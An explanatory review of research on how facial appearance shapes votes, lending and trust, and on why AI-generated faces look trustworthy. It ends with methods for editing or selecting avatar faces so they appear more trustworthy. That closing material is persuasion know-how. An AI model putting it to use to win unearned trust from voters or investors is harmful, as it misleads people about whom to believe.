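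These gains shrank when Lenz and Lawson adjusted for party loyalty, ideology and opinions of President Bush and the Iraq war. For governors, they fell to 0.2 points among light viewers and 2.2 among heavy viewers. For senators, they fell to 2.0 and 3.7. But the gap between light and heavy viewers remained, and it also remained when they adjusted for spending, incumbency and the candidates' experience. Among better-informed voters, heavy viewing made no consistent difference.

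This is good evidence against the idea that stronger candidates merely have better photographs, since that would not explain why television matters mainly to people who know little. It is weaker evidence against biased coverage because, as Herrmann and Shikano point out, television may feature good-looking candidates more often, and uninformed viewers may therefore learn more about those candidates' views. The respondents also chose how much television to watch, so heavy viewers may differ from light viewers in ways that the survey did not measure.

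IZA World of Labor's *How do candidates' looks affect their election chances?* describes a field experiment in which Ahler and colleagues (2017) gave some voters ballots with photographs of the candidates and others ballots without. Voters who saw the photographs were considerably more likely to choose the candidate with the advantage in appearance. Both groups chose among the same candidates, so the candidates' records, budgets and press coverage cannot explain the difference.

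The experiment shows that pictures can change choices, but it does not measure how many votes faces move in an ordinary election, because people saw the photographs as they were choosing. American voters have usually seen the candidates earlier, if at all, and have had time to learn other things about them. The effect may well be larger where ballots carry photographs. Lenz and Lawson cite a study by Banducci and colleagues of elections to little-known urban development boards, which used such ballots. The candidates who looked best to raters had close to a 90% chance of winning, while less appealing rivals had about a 10% chance.

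The voters most open to influence therefore seem to be those with little else to go on, because they follow politics less or because the office is obscure. In the results of Atkinson and colleagues, independents also appear to respond more than partisans. In February 2025, however, the news site PsyPost reported on three experiments in which participants again preferred competent-looking politicians, and those of higher socioeconomic status did so more strongly. Higher status tends to go with more political knowledge, though the two are different, so the result fits poorly with the idea that faces sway mainly the uninformed.

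### Evidence from other countries

Finns vote for an individual on a party's list, so candidates of the same party compete with one another. Comparing them avoids the problem that strong parties may attract better-looking people. Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara did this with official campaign photographs and raters from outside Finland, none of whom correctly named a candidate. According to IZA World of Labor, a newcomer to parliamentary politics whose beauty rating was one standard deviation higher than that of other newcomers on the list received about 20% more votes. In municipal elections the figure was 17%.

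When beauty, perceived competence and perceived trustworthiness were analysed together in the Finnish data, only beauty had a statistically significant effect on votes. The American research also found no detectable separate benefit from looking trustworthy, but it did find one from looking competent. Finnish candidates who looked beautiful also tended to look competent (correlation 0.32), so part of what raters call competence may be attractiveness. In the 2005 American study, however, the link between perceived competence and votes remained after adjustment for attractiveness. The two countries may differ, or voters may want something different when choosing among political allies than between opponents.

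In Germany the effect seems to be small. Herrmann and Shikano had American online workers rate about 1,000 district candidates from the 2009 federal election. The most attractive candidate could expect about 1.2 percentage points more of the vote than the least attractive, and looking competent had no conclusive effect. Attractiveness was related to people's choices among candidates they remembered seeing on posters, but not among the others. This would fit with faces influencing voters directly, but the difference was not statistically reliable in every analysis.

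In *Is there a beauty is beastly effect in electoral success?*, Althans, Rosar and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that women lost votes for being attractive in five German federal elections from 2005 to 2021. Some experiments on hiring managers have suggested that attractive women may face such a penalty in fields that people associate with men.

*Neuroelectrical Correlates of Trustworthiness and Dominance Judgments*, a small study of trustworthiness instead of competence, also found no advantage for candidates who looked trustworthy. Twenty people judged politicians, and the candidate who looked more trustworthy won only 43.9% of the time. The participants' hypothetical votes matched the actual winner 44.6% of the time, and the researchers suspected that they had too few judges. Most of the larger studies concern white candidates in Europe and the English-speaking world. In *Cultural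 effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences*, Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez (2017) knew of only four studies directly comparing Caucasian and Asian cultures, and described their findings as inconsistent.

Candidates' faces probably influence some votes, but how much is much less certain. The estimates that best account for party strength and competitiveness are usually smaller than a 70% success rate would suggest.

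### When the face belongs to the messenger

Voters who look at a candidate's photograph are judging someone who may soon hold office. Competence matters for that job, even if a face is poor evidence of it. An AI agent that argues for a candidate will not hold the office itself, so its apparent competence is no reason to elect the person it recommends. The agent's face can help the candidate only indirectly, by making voters more willing to listen to the agent or believe what it says.

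Looking trustworthy could matter more for an AI agent that answers voters' questions than for a candidate. A voter who asks about a tax plan has to decide whether the answer is true, and an impression of honesty bears on this more directly than an impression of leadership. This is a conjecture, because the election studies examined only candidates' faces. They found an advantage for competent-looking senators but not for honest-looking ones, which is not evidence for or against the same pattern in messengers.

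A messenger's face may have a smaller effect on votes than a candidate's. It has to change how the voter sees the agent, then what the voter believes about the candidate, and then the vote, and some of the influence can be lost at each stage. The agent also talks throughout, and its words may weaken the effect of its face. Ballew and Todorov describe research by Benjamin and Shapiro, who showed people ten-second clips from debates between candidates for governor and asked them to predict the winner. Viewers did better than chance with the sound off or muffled, but not with it on, perhaps because they began to reason about parties and policies. These viewers were making forecasts rather than voting, but their judgments changed when they could hear what the candidates said.

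An agent has a voter's attention for longer than a poster does, and can have it in private. It may also reach the people who responded most to faces in Lenz and Lawson's data, who saw candidates on television without learning much about them. An agent that explains a candidate's record gives these voters something other than the candidate's face to judge by, which should weaken the influence of appearance. But a voter who knows little about politics cannot easily check the explanation and may rely on the agent's face when deciding whether to accept it.

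If a campaign gives the agent the candidate's own face, voters see the candidate rather than a separate messenger, so the studies of candidates apply more directly. The campaign can also make the candidate look slightly more competent in every conversation, show a sterner version to voters worried about war, or blend the candidate's face with the voter's own, as researchers have already done with still photographs.

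## How faces affect loans and trust with money

Lending tests the effect of a trustworthy look more directly than voting does, because a lender has to judge whether a stranger will pay the money back. A customer who follows an AI agent's investment advice takes a similar risk. Economists have studied these judgments on websites where people lend money or rent out their homes, and psychologists have studied them in games played for small sums. People who look trustworthy often receive more money, but the advantage shrinks when decision-makers have better information, and a large study of rental prices found no advantage.

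### Borrowers' photographs on Prosper

Prosper, an American lending website launched in 2006, originally ran its loans as auctions. Borrowers posted the amount they wanted, the highest interest rate they would pay and, optionally, photographs. Lenders saw these next to the borrower's credit grade, debts and income, and offered sums in steps of $50 at a rate of their choice. If the offers covered the full amount, the borrower received a three-year loan without collateral.

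Duarte, Siegel and Young (2008), in *Trust and Credit*, drew random samples of loan requests and loans from May 2006 to January 2008 and kept those with a person in at least one photograph. This left 3,291 loans and 6,821 requests, 733 of them fully funded. For each photograph, 25 online workers in the United States, who saw no financial information, rated trustworthiness and attractiveness from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that the person would repay $100. The researchers combined the trust ratings and repayment estimates into an index, then compared borrowers in roughly the top third of the index with the rest. The results below come from the April 2009 draft, not the version published in 2012.

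On a lending site where 11% of requests succeeded, trustworthy-looking borrowers were about 4 percentage points more likely to get their loan. Duarte and colleagues then adjusted for attractiveness, sex, age, ethnicity, credit history, income, education and the terms of the request. Trustworthy-looking borrowers still attracted five more bids, a quarter of the average number. They could also offer an interest rate 1.82 percentage points lower than other borrowers and have the same chance of funding. On $8,000, about the average request, that saves about $146 in the first year. The study's estimates imply that, after the adjustments, trustworthy-looking borrowers were about 1 percentage point more likely to be funded at the same interest rate.

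Appearance also predicted repayment to some extent. Borrowers defaulted on 761 of the 3,291 loans, and at any given loan age, trustworthy-looking borrowers were 33% less likely to default than others. The gap was similar after adjusting for credit grade, income and the other factors. Lenders therefore had some basis for favouring these borrowers, even though most research finds that faces are a poor guide to character.

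This may be because the workers rated whole photographs, which the borrowers had chosen. A photograph can show a good suit or a well-kept home as well as a face. Duarte and colleagues suggest that people with a reputation to lose may reveal this through their clothes or physical features, but they cannot tell from their data what the workers were responding to.

### Attractive borrowers

In *Love & Loans*, Ravina (2007) studied the same website and reached a less favorable conclusion about lenders. Her July 2008 draft covers 11,957 loan requests from about five weeks in spring 2007. Borrowers with above-average looks were 1.41 percentage points more likely to get a loan than average-looking borrowers with the same credentials, and their interest rates were 0.81 percentage points lower. But they were about three times as likely to fall behind on their payments.

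Later versions of Ravina's paper still found that attractive borrowers were more likely to get a loan, but the other results changed. The November 2012 draft reported that attractive borrowers paid 0.60 percentage points less interest than average-looking ones and defaulted about as often. The 2019 version found that they paid similar interest rates and defaulted more. The April 2025 version agrees, and puts the advantage in getting a loan at 1.54%. The finding that good looks help borrowers get funded is therefore more reliable than any claim about their interest rates or defaults.

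Ravina also found no separate effect of looking trustworthy, whereas Duarte and colleagues found no benefit from attractiveness once they had adjusted for trustworthiness. They attribute the conflict to sample size, because her 2008 analyses of photographs used only 762 requests and 161 loans. None of those loans had yet defaulted, so she counted payments that were a month late instead. In *The effects of facial attractiveness and trustworthiness in online peer-to-peer markets*, Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2019) suggest another explanation, which is that Ravina also measured how creditworthy each borrower looked. This overlaps so much with looking trustworthy that little was left for trustworthiness to explain.

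So part of the dispute is about which of several overlapping impressions explains the effect. That question matters little to an operator choosing a face for an AI agent.

Photographs also reveal a borrower's race. In *What's in a Picture?*, Pope and Sydnor (2009) found that loan requests on Prosper with photographs of Black people were 25 to 35% less likely to receive funding than those of white people with similar credit profiles. If the people rating faces for trustworthiness share the lenders' prejudices, a study that ignores race could mistake discrimination for an effect of trustworthy-looking features. Duarte and colleagues adjusted for race.

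Good looks seem to help on charitable lending sites too. Pacific Standard's *Need a Loan?* describes a study of microfinance, small loans to people who have difficulty borrowing from banks. Borrowers one standard deviation more attractive reached their funding target about 11% sooner, the same effect as asking for $60 less on an average loan of around $700. Looks did not significantly predict default. In an experiment at Fordham University, however, researchers edited photographs of attractive loan applicants to make them slightly less attractive and showed the two versions to different participants on a mock lending site. Applicants were less likely to get the loan when shown in the more attractive version, mainly because male participants judged attractive men less favorably.

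### Hosts' photographs on Airbnb

In *Trust and reputation in the sharing economy*, Ert, Fleischer and Magen (2016) studied 175 Airbnb listings in Stockholm and found that hosts who looked more trustworthy charged more for similar apartments. This would be expected if guests prefer to stay with trustworthy-looking people. Attractiveness made no difference to prices there, although both traits influenced people's choices in a follow-up experiment.

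Jaeger and colleagues repeated the price analysis with 1,020 listings in New York and registered their plan in advance. They also adjusted for the value of the location and for Airbnb's "superhost" badge, which the earlier study had not done. Trustworthy-looking hosts did not charge more. The 95% confidence interval for the price difference associated with one standard deviation of perceived trustworthiness ran from about -3% to about +1.3%. The benefit is therefore unlikely to have exceeded $1.70 on the median nightly price of $128.50.

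In New York, hosts charged 2.8% more for each standard deviation increase in attractiveness. This difference came from unattractive hosts, who charged 6.8% less than average-looking ones, while very attractive hosts charged no more than average. Hosts also charged 3.6% more for each standard deviation increase in how broadly they smiled. When Jaeger and colleagues adjusted for smiling, race and age, trustworthy-looking hosts charged slightly less than others. This last result is hard to interpret because smiling is a large part of what makes a host look trustworthy, and the adjustment removes that part.

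The New York result is the stronger of the two on prices because it rests on almost six times as many listings. But asking prices measure guest demand only indirectly, since a host with an appealing face might keep the same price and fill more nights. *Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found 3.5% higher demand for properties whose hosts smiled in their photograph.

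Showing any face may matter more than which face it is. For *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy*, Jaeger and Efendić (2025) took real profiles from Couchsurfing, a site where people offer travellers a free bed, and removed some of the photographs. In their first experiment, 76 Dutch university students rated their willingness to stay with a host 0.85 points lower, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the profile had no photograph. In two further experiments, people also avoided hosts without photographs. In data from 461 shared car journeys, drivers with a photograph charged more for equivalent rides.

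These results do not show that a chatbot needs a face. On a site where nearly everyone posts a photograph, a missing one suggests the host has something to hide. But most people have used text chatbots without a face, so they have no reason to find its absence suspicious.

### The trust game

In a trust game, one player, the investor, chooses how much money to send to another, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount before the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor starts with 100 units and sends them all, the trustee receives 300. Both players end up with 150 if the trustee returns half, but the investor is left with nothing if the trustee keeps everything.

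The investor profits from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. The amount sent is therefore a rough measure of trust, though it also depends on the investor's generosity and willingness to take risks.

In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues used the trust game to isolate the shape of a face from clothing, hairstyle and expression. They took 20 hairless, neutral computer-generated faces and used Oosterhof and Todorov's face model to make a trustworthy and an untrustworthy version of each, three standard deviations either side of the original.

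In Study 1, 15 participants played 40 rounds as investors, one with each version of each face. They believed the trustees were real people at other universities. To make this convincing, the researchers photographed each participant, turned the photograph into a similar computer-made face and pretended to send it to the other players. Participants never learned how much a trustee had returned, so they could not adjust their strategy.

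On average, participants invested 61.91 of their 100 units in the trustworthy-looking versions, about 42% more than the 43.69 they invested in the untrustworthy-looking ones. Thirteen of the 15 participants favoured the trustworthy-looking versions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was so small. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29 units.

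The stakes in Study 1 were tiny, since 1,000 units were worth £1. In Study 3, each of 20 new participants had £5 to invest per round and was paid the outcome of one round chosen at random. Each person saw only one version of each face, which made it harder to guess the purpose of the experiment. They invested £2.80 in trustworthy-looking faces, 40% more than the £2.00 they invested in untrustworthy-looking ones.

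Study 2 added information about the trustees' past behaviour. Its 52 participants saw a grid of nine squares whose shading supposedly showed how much the trustee had returned in earlier rounds. They invested an average of 67.39 units in trustees with a good record and 20.65 in those with a bad one. The face still had a small effect, with participants investing about 6% more in trustworthy-looking trustees (45.2 units) than in untrustworthy-looking ones (42.4). The gap in investment between good and bad records was almost 17 times the gap between the two types of face. The researchers found no sign that a trustworthy look helped trustees with a good record more than those with a bad one.

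In some rounds of Study 2, participants saw only the record. Compared with those rounds, adding a trustworthy face raised investment by 1.57 units on average, and adding an untrustworthy face lowered it by 1.83. The 1.57 units is a closer guide than the 42% from Study 1 for an operator considering adding a face to a text-only agent with a known reputation.

Direct experience with a partner also weakens the influence of the face. Rezlescu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people played 15 rounds with the same partner. Over all rounds, facial trustworthiness had no statistically significant effect. But among partners who returned money reliably, those with trustworthy faces still received more. A trustworthy face may therefore increase what a reliable partner receives without protecting an unreliable one.

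### Real stakes and controlled faces

The trust games are the clearest evidence that the shape of a face can cause people to hand over more money, because nothing else differed between the two versions. They are less useful for predicting how much a bank would gain. The versions in Study 1 were six standard deviations apart, whereas an operator would normally choose between faces that all look pleasant. If investment rises evenly along the scale, each standard deviation adds about 3 units out of 100. Participants in Studies 1 and 3 also had no other information to judge by, whereas a bank's customers know its name and can compare its fees.

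Prosper's lenders risked their own money and could read a credit report, so the 1.82-point advantage in interest rates is better evidence that appearance matters in a real market. But the borrowers with trustworthy-looking photographs may have differed from the others in ways that Duarte and colleagues could not measure. Their analysis accounted for the length and complexity of each borrower's written statement, for example, but not for how friendly it sounded. If friendly people both look and write more warmly, some of the apparent effect of their faces could come from their words.

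Athey and colleagues tried to overcome both problems. They first analysed Kiva, a non-profit site for small loans, and found that borrowers who smiled in their photographs raised money faster. But smiling borrowers were also more often young and female, so the researchers generated pictures of invented borrowers, in which they could add a smile and leave the rest almost unchanged. They made the pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes.

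In their first experiment, 410 people chose between pairs of these invented borrowers. The estimates imply that people would choose a smiling borrower over an otherwise identical unsmiling one 57% of the time. Software trained on human ratings scored the smiling faces as about one standard deviation more trustworthy, but also as happier and more outgoing, so trust may explain only part of the preference.

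No money depended on participants' choices in the experiment on smiles. A second experiment sent $10 to a real borrower each participant chose, but it tested glasses and sunglasses instead of smiles. Sunglasses reduced a borrower's chance of being chosen to about 39%. Participants in both experiments received none of the repayments, so their decision was closer to a donation than an investment. They also compared two people side by side, whereas a bank's customer usually sees one avatar and can only accept or refuse its offer.

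This evidence supports a modest effect when people know little about the person asking for money, but it does not justify applying the 42% premium to an established bank's sales.

### When an operator picks the face

In ordinary lending, the bank decides whether to trust the borrower. An avatar that sells investments reverses these roles, because the customer has the money and the bank presents a face to ask for it. This puts the customer in the position of a Prosper lender or an investor in the trust game. The lending studies are therefore more relevant to AI sellers and advisers than the election studies, in which voters judged the candidate's own face.

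On Prosper, the person in the photograph also had to repay the loan, so their clothes, their surroundings or perhaps their features could reflect how reliable they were. This link between appearance and repayment does not carry over to an AI agent, because an operator picks the agent's face.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of human advisers are honest, and that 40% of the honest ones and 30% of the dishonest ones look trustworthy. A trustworthy-looking adviser then has an 84% chance of being honest, compared with 77% for the others, so the face provides a little information. Now suppose AI agents replace the advisers, 80% of their operators are honest, and every operator picks a trustworthy face. The face now provides no information, because the chance that the operator behind it is honest is the same 80% as for the whole market, and a customer who still expects 84% is too trusting.

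A trustworthy face could even become a warning sign. If 90% of dishonest operators but only 60% of honest ones sought out such a face, the chance that an agent with one was giving honest advice would fall to 73%.

Rezlescu and colleagues argue that a cue to trustworthiness is informative only if it is hard to imitate, since otherwise everyone who wants to appear trustworthy will adopt it. They call the shape of a face "unfakeable" because people can change it only by surgery, though they do not claim that it reveals character. This does not hold for avatars, because a designer can change an avatar's face as easily as its clothes.

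The features that borrowers can already choose suggest what might happen when an AI agent's face can be chosen. Athey and colleagues found that details borrowers can change in their Kiva photographs, such as smiling or wearing sunglasses, were related to funding but did not help predict who would repay. This is weak evidence, because none of the other information they had about the borrowers helped either. The appendix to *Words Matter*, a study of the language in Prosper's loan requests, describes a clearer case. Herzenstein and colleagues (2011) counted how many favourable or sympathetic identities borrowers claimed in their text, such as trustworthy, hardworking or religious. Borrowers who claimed more of them attracted more money and defaulted more often.

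People may keep relying on faces even when it doesn't help them. In *What's in a Face?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), participants decided on loan applications taken from real lending records with known outcomes. The experiment varied whether and how they saw the borrower's face. A machine-learning algorithm could predict repayment partly from the photographs, but seeing them did not improve the participants' decisions. The paper concludes that participants read the faces with various biases and relied on them too much. The participants were students at Peking University, and professional loan officers might do better.

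Human sellers seldom fully exploit people's habit of judging trustworthiness by appearance. *What do Airbnb hosts reveal by posting photographs online* (2020) reports that even the quality of a photograph affects how trustworthy a host looks, and that hosts seem unaware of such effects when they choose their pictures. A company that runs an AI agent can measure how the agent's appearance affects users' trust.

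A chosen face can still become informative if the operator keeps it for years. Customers would then associate it with good or bad service, as they do with a company's logo. They would be relying on the agent's record instead of the shape of its face, and in the trust game the record was by far the better protection. This works only if the operator keeps the same face when the record turns bad.

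## Why generated faces look trustworthy and how designers can increase it

People rate ordinary computer-generated portraits as slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real people, so an operator that uses a generated face probably starts with a small advantage. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) reports that earlier studies of older face generators found the opposite, with generated faces rated less trustworthy than real ones.

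Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2022 that people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. They compared 400 photographs with 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, people could barely tell the two apart, and 219 participants classified only 59% correctly even with training and feedback. To test whether impressions of trustworthiness might help people identify the fakes, Nightingale and Farid had 223 other people rate the trustworthiness of 128 of the faces from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Nightingale told Scientific American that they had expected the opposite.

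In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), including Nightingale and Farid, added faces from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The table combines Nightingale and Farid's 2022 averages with those in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

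| Type of face | Mean trust rating, 2022 | Mean trust rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4.48 | 4.03 |
| GAN | 4.82 | 4.36 |
| Diffusion model | not tested | 4.70 |

The gap between GAN faces and photographs was almost the same in both studies, at 0.34 and 0.33 points. Both studies drew these faces from the same collection, so the second result shows that new raters responded the same way, but not that every GAN has this effect. Ratings of both types fell by about 0.45 points between the studies, more than the gap itself, so ratings can be safely compared only within a study.

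The diffusion faces scored 0.67 points higher than the photographs. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference is a Cohen's d of about 0.45, close to a medium effect. Yet people found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. In a separate experiment, 169 participants classified 96 faces as real or artificial with an average accuracy of 58.4%.

The "newer" generator in this comparison is probably more than two years old. The study appeared in the *Journal of Vision*, and news outlets covered it in July 2026 (Polskie Radio, *People trust AI-generated faces more than real ones, study finds*, 2026), but the researchers had begun collecting judgments by June 2024 (Content Authenticity Initiative, *This Month in Generative AI*, 2024). More recent generators may have closed the gap in realism. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated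 images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not distinguish AI pictures of familiar faces from real photographs.

### Averageness

The best-known explanation is that generated faces are unusually average. Psychologists often picture faces as points in a space, with the average face at the centre. Most faces lie fairly close to it, and these seem familiar even to people who have never seen them. Familiar-looking faces tend to seem trustworthy, so a generator that mostly produces faces near the centre would produce trustworthy-looking ones without anyone intending it.

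GANs do this for a technical reason. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and lists far from the mean often produce distorted pictures. Engineers therefore pull the numbers towards the mean before generating the face. This step, known as the truncation trick, improves picture quality but reduces variety.

Ivory and Nightingale tested the explanation on 1,200 images: 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 faces McGuire and colleagues had made with Adobe's Firefly. Software located 478 points on each face. Ivory and Nightingale aligned the faces, then averaged the points of the photographs separately for men and women in four racial groups, which gave eight prototypes. They measured each face's averageness by how close its points lay to its group's prototype, and compared this with the ratings McGuire and colleagues had collected.

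Both kinds of generated face were more average than the photographs, by about half a standard deviation. But averageness predicted trust only in some groups. Ivory and Nightingale tested 24 combinations of source, gender and race. In ten, more average faces looked more trustworthy, and in one, photographs of East Asian men, they looked less so. The other 13 showed no reliable relationship. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would come out significant by chance.

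The relationship was strongest for GAN-generated faces of white women, whose ratings rose 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness. Averageness was not reliably related to ratings of generated East Asian faces or photographs of white people.

Averageness does not explain most of the trust gap between GAN faces and photographs. Averaged over the eight groups, each standard deviation increase in averageness was associated with 0.29 more points of trust for GAN faces and 0.07 for photographs. GAN faces were half a standard deviation more average than photographs, which would account for between 0.03 and 0.15 points of the 0.33-point gap.

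Averageness also cannot explain why diffusion faces scored higher than GAN faces, because the two were equally average. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that the truncation trick inflates trust in GAN faces, while diffusion models reproduce the natural variety of human faces. This explanation fits poorly with their measurements, in which the diffusion faces were about as close to the prototypes as the GAN faces and varied slightly less.

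The measure covers only the shape of the face, but the raters could also see skin, hair, clothes, lighting and background. A face with ordinary proportions and flawless skin may look far more or less typical than its landmarks suggest.

### Attractiveness and polish

Generated faces also tend to be rated as more attractive than real ones. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators with requests for people, such as a Korean nurse or a German lawyer, that didn't mention looks. 550 American adults rated 1,374 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and the average for each of the 23 generators with enough rated images was between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

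Developers may have caused this by filtering the training pictures and tuning the models towards results users like, though Alvero and colleagues could not separate these causes. Newer versions have not clearly reduced the gap. Faces from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1.81 points above the photographs, down from 2.06 for its predecessor, but the gap for Midjourney, another image generator, grew from 0.97 to 1.62 over three versions.

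Generated faces can look more attractive than real ones even when hair and clothing are hidden. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people rated greyscale faces cropped to an oval that showed only the inner face. The AI faces averaged 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness, and the real faces averaged 3.55.

Beauty probably explains little of the trust gap. Attractive people generally make a good impression, but the effect was small when Alvero and colleagues tested it in a simulated hiring task. They asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some saw profiles with photographs of real people, and others saw the same profiles with AI faces chosen for their beauty. In earlier ratings of attractiveness, the AI faces averaged 5.75 and the real ones 2.99.

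Applicants with the beautiful AI faces scored only 0.13 points higher for trustworthiness (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.258), or about 0.05 points for each extra point of attractiveness. They reached the interview stage slightly more often (84.8% against 82.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The profiles also described each applicant's qualifications, which probably reduced the influence of the face. In that respect, the task is more like a conversation with a bank's avatar than rating bare portraits is. This suggests that the 0.67-point lead of diffusion faces would shrink once people have other information.

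The AI faces had a slightly larger effect on the real people who appeared alongside them. Participants who had seen the AI faces rated the same real applicants 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness than participants who had seen only real faces. They also sent 72.5% of these applicants to interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Retouched photographs had no such effect. If this carries over to banking, an attractive avatar could make a bank's human advisers look less trustworthy by comparison, although the experiment used faces far more attractive than generators usually produce.

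In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 817 American adults either professional photographs or AI-generated headshots of the same people, to separate the effect of AI rendering from the effect of showing a different person. Participants judged the AI headshots to be better pictures, but on average did not find the people in them significantly more trustworthy.

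So when a professional photographs the real person, AI generation seems to add little or no trust. This suggests that generated faces had an advantage in the study by McGuire and colleagues partly because it compared different kinds of picture. The real photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, while Adobe trained Firefly on its stock images and openly licensed pictures. Stock photographs usually show well-lit models with pleasant expressions, and Firefly may have learned to produce the same look.

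Smiling is a less likely explanation for the GAN faces, because Nightingale and Farid matched the photographs to them in posture and expression. It remains a plausible explanation for the diffusion faces. Ivory and Nightingale's statistical model explained about 41% of the variation in trust ratings. The model included averageness, source, gender and race, but not expression.

### Whether trustworthy faces have to look real

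Another possibility is that people trust generated faces because they look especially human. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged some generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. They first reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data and found the effect for white faces but not for others. They then repeated the test with 124 white Americans, using the white faces from the same collection.

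Miller and colleagues attribute the racial difference to StyleGAN2's training pictures. About 69% of them showed white people, which would have made the model best at capturing what is typical of white faces. Participants had little idea they were being fooled, and those who mistook more AI faces for real ones were more confident in their answers.

Later studies have not always found this effect. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 looked at 20 photographs and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each, and judged the photographs to be real far more often than the Firefly faces. Sulimani and colleagues also found no hyperrealism. The table shows how often participants called each type of face human.

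| Study | Faces | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | White, GAN | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | Non-white, GAN | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, new experiment | White, GAN | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Four racial groups, diffusion | 43% | 74% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | White, cropped and greyscale | 35% | 65% |

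The generator probably explains much of the difference between Miller's result and Ivory's, though the experiments differed in other ways. Ivory and colleagues showed participants labelled examples of real and generated faces before the test, which may have taught them what to look for. Participants who said they relied more on how smooth the skin looked were more accurate.

However, people in a new experiment again found generated faces more authentic than photographs, according to University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026). A Chinese newspaper article, 刘's *AI生成的脸为何比真人更“顺眼”？* (2026), reports that 126 people aged 18 to 89 rated 80 faces, half of them generated, while researchers scanned their brains. The bias was stronger in older adults, who are a large part of the market for financial advice.

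When participants looked at generated faces, the scans showed less activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps people notice reasons to be cautious. But this activity did not differ significantly between younger and older people, so it does not explain why older people showed more bias.

Realism does not seem to explain why generated faces look trustworthy. In the study by McGuire and colleagues, the diffusion faces looked less real than the GAN faces but more trustworthy. An avatar therefore does not have to pass for a human to benefit from a trustworthy appearance.

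### Moving a face along a trait direction

A designer can also make a face look more trustworthy on purpose. The basic method is to describe the face as a list of numbers and change them in the direction that raises trust ratings fastest:

f' = f + αw

Here f and f' are the coordinates of the original and new faces, w is the trait direction, and α is the step size. A positive α makes the face look more trustworthy, and a negative α makes it look less trustworthy.

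To find w, researchers have people rate a few hundred or more faces whose coordinates they know. They then fit a linear regression, which estimates how much the average rating changes when each coordinate increases by one unit. Suppose a model has only two coordinates, and the estimates are 0.3 rating points per unit for the first and 0.4 for the second. Scaling these numbers so that the direction has length 1 gives w = (0.6, 0.8).

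A step of α = 1 moves a face at (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). This raises its predicted rating by 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 points, more than any other step of the same length would.

Oosterhof and Todorov's face model, which Rezlescu and colleagues also used for their trust games, has 50 coordinates for shape and produces bald, obviously computer-made faces. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, applied the method to realistic pictures. They collected more than a million ratings of about 1,000 StyleGAN2 faces on 34 traits, then learned a direction for each trait in the generator's coordinates. A designer can add a trait's direction to a StyleGAN2 face and get a portrait that looks like a photograph.

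Designers can do this without a theory of what makes a face look trustworthy. *Face evaluation* (2025), a retrospective on this research, contrasts such data-driven models with the standard approach of starting from a theory. The regression uses all the coordinates at once, so the direction it finds can combine many small changes across the face, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

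A straight line describes ratings well only near the faces that people rated, and a large step along it can produce a caricature, such as the openly happy faces at the trustworthy extreme of Oosterhof and Todorov's model. The step can also change traits that correlate with trust in the ratings, including apparent age, femininity or skin colour, so a designer who tries to make a face look more trustworthy may also make it look younger, more feminine and more smiling.

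A designer can remove an unwanted change by subtracting the part of w that points in its direction. If u is the direction for smiling, also of length 1, the corrected direction is w − (w·u)u, where w·u measures how much the two overlap, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. With an overlap of 0.6, a step along the corrected direction raises the predicted trust rating by only 80% as much as a step of the same length along w.

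Diffusion models are less precise but easier to use, because the designer can describe the face in words. The Content Authenticity Initiative gives the example "a professional photo of a middle-aged executive". A designer can ask for a kind-looking adviser in the same way, generate many versions and keep the best.

### Picking the best of many faces

Designers can generate many faces and pick the one rated most trustworthy, without access to the generator's coordinates. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of 10 random faces will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest-rated of 100 about 2.5, and the highest-rated of 1,000 about 3.2, so each further gain requires many more faces.

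These figures assume that the designer knows exactly how trustworthy each face looks to the average person. A small panel of raters will sometimes pick a face that its members happen to find more trustworthy than most people would. This reduces the expected gain to the ideal gain multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between faces.

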